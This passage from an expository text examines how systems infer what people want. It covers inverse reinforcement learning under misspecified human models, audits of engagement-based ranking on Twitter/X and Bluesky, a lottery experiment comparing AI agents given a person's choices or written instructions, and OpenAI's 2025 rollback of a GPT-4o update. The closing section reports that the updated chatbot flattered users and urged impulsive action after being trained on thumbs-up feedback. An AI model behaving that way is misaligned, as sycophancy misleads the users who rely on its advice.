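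The damage can be much greater in more complex cases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a distant one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. With the correct model, the observer would know that the agent's route is no evidence about the distant reward. Chan and colleagues also found that some biases made inference easier than perfect rationality would, as long as the observer knew about them.

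Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that people's preferences relate to their behaviour in a much more complex way than any of the standard models assume, and worked out mathematically which errors each model can tolerate. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that a very wide class of models can't guarantee accurate inference if the person's actual behaviour differs from the model by even an arbitrarily small amount. Arbitrarily small errors about how much the person discounts the future, or how their surroundings respond to what they do, have the same effect. They concluded that reliable inference in the real world would be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively difficult, to guarantee.

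*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it begins with a negative theorem. For any assumed model of human behaviour, any set of observed actions from a continuous range and any margin of error, however small, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer saw and almost nowhere else.

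They then ruled out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward of something has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Ordinary choices often behave this way, since making doughnuts better will not at some point start sending Nora home to her salad. Under this condition they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

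Here c is a positive constant that depends on how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. The model's error is the average distance between the action probabilities it predicts and the person's actual ones. A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this in simple mazes and in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In the mazes they simulated agents who were short-sighted or who underestimated the risk of slipping off course. For the game they also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers' model came closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank, with no sign of a sudden jump.

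The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every case, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error in well-behaved cases. For recommending suppers, a bound on the average is probably good enough. A machine that can do things people can't undo would need something closer to the guarantee. The experiments are also easier than the real problem. In each one, the researchers had to infer a single number, such as the position of the pad, and they already knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a crash was intended. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a correct model of the person would lead to only one reward function, which sets aside the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

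Even a good model of Nora's habits may go out of date as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error treated a person's policy as fixed, and develops methods for people who are still finding out what they like. If Nora moved to the neighbourhood two weeks ago, she may have made some of her 8 visits just to find out whether the doughnuts were any good. Her choices in the second week would then be better evidence of whether she likes them than those in the first.

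## Treating engagement as preference: an audit of Twitter's feed

Social media companies interpret the behaviour of millions of people, typically by assuming that people want to see whatever they react to.

Suppose Omar follows 200 accounts on Twitter, which changed its name to X in July 2023. When he opens the app, a program has to choose which posts to put at the top of his feed. It predicts how likely he is to react to each post in several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

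score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by predicted engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would share a tweet, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's program reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

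The weights can matter as much as the predictions. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose Omar has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. If he has a 2% chance each of liking and replying to an insult to the party he votes for, the insult scores 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56. The insult ranks above the photo, although he is five times as likely to like the photo.

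Ranking by this score treats Omar's reply as evidence that he wants more posts of the same kind. This is a revealed preference assumption, but it is less justified than Samuelson's because Omar never chose between the insult and the photo. His reply shows only that, once he saw the insult, he preferred answering it to scrolling on. He may have replied because he was furious or because he enjoys arguing.

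### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested the assumption by asking people about the tweets in their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-based timeline. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This reverse-chronological timeline was the baseline because it depends on whom people follow but not on predictions of what they will react to.

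Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to people on the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering "No", "Indifferent" or "Yes", which the researchers scored as −1, 0 and 1.

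The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' averages varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Engagement-based minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
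| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The raw averages, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) published with an earlier version of the paper, make these units easier to judge. The share of tweets that were hostile to the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. On the scale from −1 to 1, people's average wish to see the tweets they were shown rose from 0.51 to 0.53 for all tweets and fell from 0.52 to 0.47 for political ones. People therefore wanted most of what either timeline showed them, including political tweets.

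Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. But people wanted the tweets it showed them barely more overall, and wanted its political tweets less, which suggests that time spent is not a good measure of what people want. The researchers had predicted that the timeline's tweets would make readers feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but they reported more of all four emotions, including happiness.

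The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline because news outlets post often and take up much of it, and because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Feelings measured straight after a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. But *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users that found a change in opinion. Moving users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks increased their engagement and made them more conservative on several issues.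 Moving users the other way had no comparable effect. If a feed can change what people think, their later reactions partly reflect the feed's influence.

### A timeline built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. They ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by the answers to the last question, kept the top ten and broke ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to the other political side. Because the answers are scored in whole points, this penalty can only reorder tweets that received the same answer.

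| | Chronological | Engagement-based | Stated preference | Stated preference with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The first row is high for the last two timelines because the researchers used those same answers to select the tweets. The other rows are more informative. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, the stated-preference timeline contained less anger and hostility, and its tweets made readers happier.

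In doing so, it also reduced exposure to opposing views. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement-based timeline. Milli and colleagues found that the penalty cut this share to 17% without showing people more tweets from their own side.

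These results come from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that Omar would be glad to read. The penalty also reflects the researchers' judgement about what is good for public debate. Participants had not asked for it, although by their own answers it left them no worse off.

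### Why more time can mean less value

A company that cares only about its users' happiness could still mistakenly maximise the time they spend on its platform. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will put it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been the right choice.

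In their model, two systems share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and responds to whatever is in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants. Omar reads one post after another under these rules:

- Every post costs him W, the value of what he could have done with the time instead.
- Until he has had enough, a post is worth v to system 2 on average. After each post there is a probability q that he wants more. Otherwise he has had enough, and further posts are worth nothing to him.
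- With probability p, a post appeals to system 1, and he goes on to the next one automatically, whether or not he has had enough.

He leaves once he has had enough and the latest post does not appeal to system 1. On average he reads 1/(1 − q) posts that he wants and then p/(1 − p) that he does not, which gives:

average posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

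Raising either probability makes the visit longer. Raising q adds posts that he wants, as long as v is greater than W, whereas raising p only adds posts that he doesn't want. Suppose W is 1, v is 3, and the company tries two changes to his feed.

| | q | p | Posts read | Posts wanted | Net value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Posts stay worthwhile for longer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
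| Posts are harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes increase his reading from 9 posts to 14, but one makes the visit far more valuable to him and the other makes it nearly worthless. Companies usually evaluate such changes with A/B tests, showing two versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. A company that recorded only session length could not tell these two versions apart, however many people took part. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, just as reversing the sign of b and of every value left Nora's choices unchanged.

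System 2 also decides whether to open the app, foreseeing what system 1 will do there. In this example, once p rises above 10/11 (about 0.91), an average visit has negative value and Omar stops coming. The company would see his sessions grow longer until he suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged.

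To tell the two kinds of feed apart, a company needs data that reflect system 2 alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount can help. The company could ask a sample of users whether their last visit was worth the time, or look at when people come back, which Agarwal and colleagues have used to separate lasting value from momentary appeal. It could also interrupt the feed after randomly chosen posts, long enough for people to think. In the table's second row, Omar would want to continue after 9 posts out of 14, and in the third after only 4.

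All of this depends on treating system 2's preferences as the real ones, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we cannot avoid. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment in which some recommendations matched what people actually wanted to read and others matched what they would ideally want to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The enjoyment was presumably real, so a model that gives it no value leaves something out.

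### Studies of X and Bluesky published in 2026

Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. For each person, the researchers then correlated the person's ranking of the values with how strongly the "For You" feed, X's engagement-based timeline, promoted posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that they were reversed.

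Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The feed's promotion of those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's values. People had thus chosen accounts that suited their values, but the ranking tended slightly to promote the posts that suited them less. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

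The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on party and type of engagement. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes too far in saying the paper shows that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement was likes and reposts, and people tended to like and repost content that reflected their own values.

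The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 engagements by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They also say that nobody has yet tested the explanation causally. It has some support from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the program's reply predictions had been the largest source of "ragebait". He added that X had since given them a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has not published data that would let others check this.

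In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people say which of the same 19 values they wanted their feed to promote. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. But people recognised their own settings in the feed only 72.6% of the time when it promoted one value, and 61.5% of the time when it promoted several.

Outside researchers can't normally change X's algorithm. William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design let them build their own feeds and assign people to them at random. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts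 by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third demoted posts from people who post extremely often and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted constructive ones.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The researchers built this feed themselves, so that result partly confirms that it worked as designed and is less revealing than what people did and felt. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, and after the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based one. So a company could remove a good deal of outrage without making its users enjoy the platform less, at least on a left-leaning network over two months. We can't tell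 from this experiment whether a feed tuned by a large company, with far more data, would have raised engagement.

### Calibrating common signals with a rare one

If likes and replies are unequal evidence of what people want, a company could weight each accordingly. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) propose a way to find those weights. They treat whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimate its probability from everything the user did with the tweet. To connect behaviour to value, they use an "anchor", a rare signal whose meaning they think they know. For Twitter, they choose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

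Suppose people press the button on 1% of the tweets they don't value and never on the others. If they press it on 0.4% of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value 40% (0.4/1) of those tweets. If they press it on 0.1% of the tweets they share, they don't value 10% of those. The company can then give more weight to a share than to a reply, and it can weight combinations of behaviours in the same way. Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted their model to data from millions of Twitter users and found that sharing was stronger evidence of value than replying, and replying was stronger evidence than clicking.

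The button must meet three conditions for the method to work. Pressing it must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. Pressing it must not cause other engagement, which is plausible because people usually press it last. And a press must be equally conclusive whatever the user did before it.

The 1% in the example is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how often people press the button on tweets they don't value. The rate may also vary. If people who reply in anger press the button on only 0.5% of unwanted tweets, because they want to keep arguing, then 80% of the tweets they reply to are unwanted instead of 40%. The full model allows for some such differences, but using it then requires knowing how often people perform certain other actions on tweets they value and on tweets they don't.

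Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with ones that an algorithm chose. They assumed that the algorithm's choices were valuable more often, and that people behave the same way towards a valued tweet in either set. They warned that the method is rough, because if the algorithm had been optimised for clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

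The later audit makes this warning more serious, because it found that people overall wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less. The audit does not refute the assumption, which uses random recommendations as the baseline instead of the newest tweets. But a company that calibrates its feed this way assumes that its old algorithm found valuable tweets, which is part of what it needs to find out. Milli, Belli and Hardt also assessed their model by whether its results made sense as a measure of value, since engagement figures could not show whether it measured value correctly. Whether users would be better off with the model remains untested.

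### How far to trust what people say

Economists have long trusted people's choices over their statements, partly because people shape their answers to suit a questioner or to think well of themselves. The audit is open to this objection. Suppose the engagement-based timeline contained 10 more angry tweets per 100 political tweets, and readers secretly wanted to see them. If half of those readers were embarrassed and answered "Indifferent" instead of "Yes", the average would fall by 0.05, which is about the size of the whole gap between the two timelines' political tweets.

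Shuffling the tweets removes some biases from the comparison, such as a habit of answering "Yes" to everything, but not a bias against angry tweets when one timeline has more of them. Still, participants did not seem very embarrassed to say they wanted such tweets. A third of the political tweets in their stated-preference timeline attacked political opponents, almost the same share as in the engagement-based one, and embarrassment should have reduced that share. Milli and colleagues also got similar results when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets, so the finding that Twitter promoted anger does not depend only on participants' answers.

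The wording of the question also affects the answer. Someone who says "No" to more tweets like a certain one may be objecting to its topic, its author or its tone. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should favour, but their ideas of an ideal feed partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. A company that treated such ideas as personal taste might show Omar a lot of reporting that he thinks other people should see but scrolls past himself.

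The same young adults judged feeds as a whole and cared about the balance of views in them. Questions about single posts miss this preference. Omar might say "Yes" to each of ten tweets that agree with him and still not want a feed made up of those ten. The stated-preference timeline may therefore be one-sided partly because users judged tweets one at a time, though some people probably do want to hear only from their own side.

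Answers to surveys can also be checked against later behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. People have no reason to come back for the sake of a survey, so this is evidence that the answers contain information that clicks don't. But people's statements aren't always the better guide. In an experiment with lotteries, choices conveyed people's preferences better than their written instructions did. Surveys are rare on social media and reactions are plentiful, so a company will need both, and it has most reason to trust a signal when the person had time to think before giving it.

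## Choices against written instructions: a lottery experiment

Suppose Lena tells an AI agent to buy her the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. It buys a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use a similar example to ask whether an agent learns more from people's instructions or from their past choices. Their paper provides the strongest recent evidence for learning from behaviour, which in the Twitter audit was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

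The subjects were American adults, recruited online, who chose between lotteries. Lotteries suit the question because the prizes and probabilities are on the screen, so we don't have to guess what people believed about their options. The final sample of 267 excludes 6 people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

Subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known inconsistencies. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions and could look at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs themselves.

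For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents, both using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. Data-AI received the subject's first 13 choices, and Prompt-AI received the written instructions. An agent's score was the share of the 13 new choices that it predicted correctly.

Each subject's bonus depended on one randomly selected decision, either one of their own new choices or one that an agent made for them. Subjects therefore had a financial reason to write useful instructions and to choose what they wanted. They didn't know that their new choices would be used to test the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices fit their instructions.

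### How well each agent predicted new choices

| Information about the subject | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the model's score without any information about the subject, which was 65%. Instructions raised that score by 6 points and choices raised it by 9.

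Two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs that tested for inconsistencies, were enough to match the written instructions, even though two choices have only four possible outcomes and the instructions averaged 239 characters. Two choices from easy pairs were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those alike.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write instructions based on each subject's 13 choices. Claude's instructions were about as useful as the choices, so text can convey the information. They were also more than six times as long as the subjects' own and mentioned expected value, the average a lottery would pay if played many times, much more often. But Claude was summarising a record of choices, so this doesn't show that subjects knew their preferences and just couldn't express them. The main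 results held with GPT-5.4, another language model, but the instructions it wrote were no better than people's own.

The new questions also closely resembled the old ones. Some had the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large, and most of the others had slightly different numbers. This favours past choices over written instructions, because an agent can look up what the subject did in the matching question. The resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since two past choices match at most a few of the new questions. But Lena's travel agent would face decisions much less like her earlier ones, and a written rule such as "no layovers over five hours" might then be more useful than a list of past bookings.

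The results also varied between people. Data-AI did better for 46% of subjects, Prompt-AI did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because an agent could win by a single question. The gap was smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, perhaps because they wrote better instructions.

Before seeing any results, subjects had to choose which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A company therefore can't rely on users to know whether to show an agent their choices or give it written instructions. The company could hold back a few of each user's choices and check which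 method predicts them better.

An agent that has both a person's choices and their written instructions needs a way to settle conflicts between them. When Data-AI and Prompt-AI disagreed, an agent with both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it used Claude and 49% of the time if it used GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects differences in how the two companies train their models. Lena could therefore get a different flight depending on which company's model her agent uses, even if she gives it the same information.

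### The common ratio effect

Six of the 13 pairs tested for the kind of inconsistency shown below. The probabilities in the example come from one set of these questions, and the prizes are illustrative.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| Second pair | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

Many people take the $30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $40 in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because multiplying every chance of winning in the first pair by the same number, here one quarter, gives the second pair.

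Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, doesn't allow this combination. It assumes that a person attaches a utility u to each amount of money and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, Lena prefers the safer option in the first pair when

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

and in the second pair when

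0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

Dividing both sides of the second condition by 0.25 gives the first. So unless she is indifferent, she must choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. If she takes the $30, then $40 must be worth less than 1.25 times what $30 is worth to her. If she takes the 20% chance of $40, then $40 must be worth more than 1.25 times what $30 is worth to her.

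An example can also explain the theory's requirement without algebra. Lena draws a ball from a bag containing three black balls and one white ball. She gets nothing if it is black, and the option she chose from the first pair if it is white. The safer option now gives her a 25% chance of $30, and the riskier one gives her a 20% chance of $40 (a quarter of 80%). These are the options in the second pair. Her choice matters only if she draws white, and she then faces the first pair again, so it seems odd to want something different.

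This argument relies on the independence principle, which requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Here the third "lottery" is getting nothing for certain.

Lena could reply that if she turned down a certain $30 and won nothing, she would know that her own choice had cost her the money. In the second pair, she will probably win nothing whatever she chooses, and she may never know whether the other option would have paid. If she cares about such regret, the two pairs differ in a way that a list of prizes and probabilities leaves out.

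### Predicting a choice and endorsing it

Suppose Lena makes the inconsistent pair of choices, then repeats it in the new questions. A model that copies her pattern gets both right, while a model that follows expected utility theory gets only one right, because it must predict the safer option twice or the riskier option twice. Now suppose the story about the bag would persuade her to change her second choice. The expected utility model would then better describe what she endorses, despite its lower score. The score doesn't reflect this because it counts her later choices as correct whether or not she would endorse them.

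A participant's written instructions have the same problem. If she writes "always take the safer option", Prompt-AI loses a point each time she breaks this rule. She may have described her preferences badly, or she may want to follow the rule but fail to. In the second case, an agent that obeyed her instructions would lose points for doing what she wanted.

This matters for Ellis and Huang's finding about inconsistent subjects. They counted how many inconsistencies of this type each subject showed in the first 13 choices, from none to four. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in Prompt-AI's score and 2.6 in Data-AI's, which implies a gap of about 7 points for people who showed four.

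Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how much she values different amounts of money, while others also have to explain how they treat probabilities. But people who break a rule they believe in would produce the same result, since their instructions would state the rule and their choices would not follow it. The instructions Claude wrote can't show which explanation is right, because they describe what people did, including any mistakes.

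Other evidence suggests that copying inconsistencies was not the main reason past choices worked so well. The economic model in the last row of the first table combines expected utility theory with the standard choice formula and estimates how strongly each person avoids risk. It can treat the common ratio effect only as random error, yet its score of 75% was statistically indistinguishable from Data-AI's. Much of the useful information in the choices was therefore probably a general attitude to risk, which people are more likely to endorse than a particular pair of conflicting answers.

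The setting also helped, because nobody was tired at the end of a working day or standing at the door of a doughnut shop, and the screen showed each lottery's average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what people truly prefer when impatience or the wish to make a good impression makes their choices differ from their statements. Their experiment is good evidence that people can convey an attitude to risk through their choices, but much weaker evidence about what an agent should learn from late-night purchases.

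### Whether people stand by inconsistent choices

One way to test whether these patterns are mistakes is to show people the conflict and let them choose again. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave a puzzle closely related to the common ratio example to Leonard Savage, who helped to develop expected utility theory. Savage's answers violated the theory. After thinking it over, he changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

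In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested 29 people. Each person made a choice that followed or broke the principle, read an argument for doing the opposite, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common response. The sample was small and the money imaginary, but other researchers later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and violations were again about as common after the arguments as before. Among those who changed their minds, about as many gave up the principle as adopted it.

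Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included independence and transitivity, which requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. If people chose a rule, it might then be used to make a paid decision for them. On average, about 85% of people chose each of the six rules, while about 10% chose a rule that required the opposite.

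The subjects then chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to break the rules. Of those who had chosen the independence rule, 75% broke it at least once. The researchers showed subjects each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. They later repeated the test for the independence rule with 500 people online.

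| Rule that people had chosen and then broken | Cases | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

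In the remaining cases, people changed something but didn't resolve the conflict in either of these two ways.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count choices as mistakes if people later changed them to fit a rule they had chosen beforehand. This seems right in most cases for transitivity, but the evidence is much less clear for independence, the rule that matters for the common ratio effect. In the laboratory, people changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, but the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved. They may have stood by both the rule and their choices, misunderstood the explanation or been tired of revising.

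The last row gives another reason for caution: online, people who had chosen the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it as often as others did for independence. The opposite rule requires people to reverse their preference every time, which hardly anyone would defend as a general rule. A revision may therefore show only that people tend to go along with a rule once they have chosen it. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who understood the experiment less well were more likely to choose the opposite rule, so some of these revisions probably reflect confusion.

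They also gave the online subjects a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought generally led people to independence, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Some common ratio choices are mistakes by the person's own standards, and others appear to be choices that people would defend. An agent that forced all of Lena's choices to fit expected utility theory might override a real dislike of regret, while one that copied them all might repeat an error she would want to correct. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, argue that people's "untutored" choices between lotteries may reflect mistakes, and propose confronting people with their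 inconsistencies to get a better measure. This makes the normative assumption that a choice made after seeing the conflict has more authority than the one made before. The assumption is reasonable if the explanation is fair to both sides, but Slovic and Tversky's results show that people can be talked into either position.

Lena's agent could show her the two conflicting choices, tell her the story about the bag and the reply about regret, and ask what she wants. If she keeps both choices, the agent has little reason to overrule her. If she changes one, it should learn from the revised answer, even if this makes it worse at predicting what she will do when nobody reminds her.

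## Training chatbots on users' approval

Lena's agent can ask her what she wants, but a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, which are cheaper than asking each user.

Suppose Ravi asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job and put his savings into a food truck. The chatbot could work through his figures and show that he would run out of money in five months, or it could call the plan brave and tell him to trust his instincts. If people like Ravi press thumbs-up more often for the second reply, a company that rewards its chatbot for thumbs-ups will get more replies like it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them when the facts don't justify it.

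### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users too much. The company explained what had happened in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score replies on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

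The combined update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

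OpenAI's first explanation was more confident about the cause than its second. In the first, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive "as a result". In the second, its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

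OpenAI established that it added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic and that its tests missed this, but not how much the thumbs data contributed. Measuring that would have required training the same update without the data and comparing the two models, and neither of OpenAI's explanations reports such a comparison.

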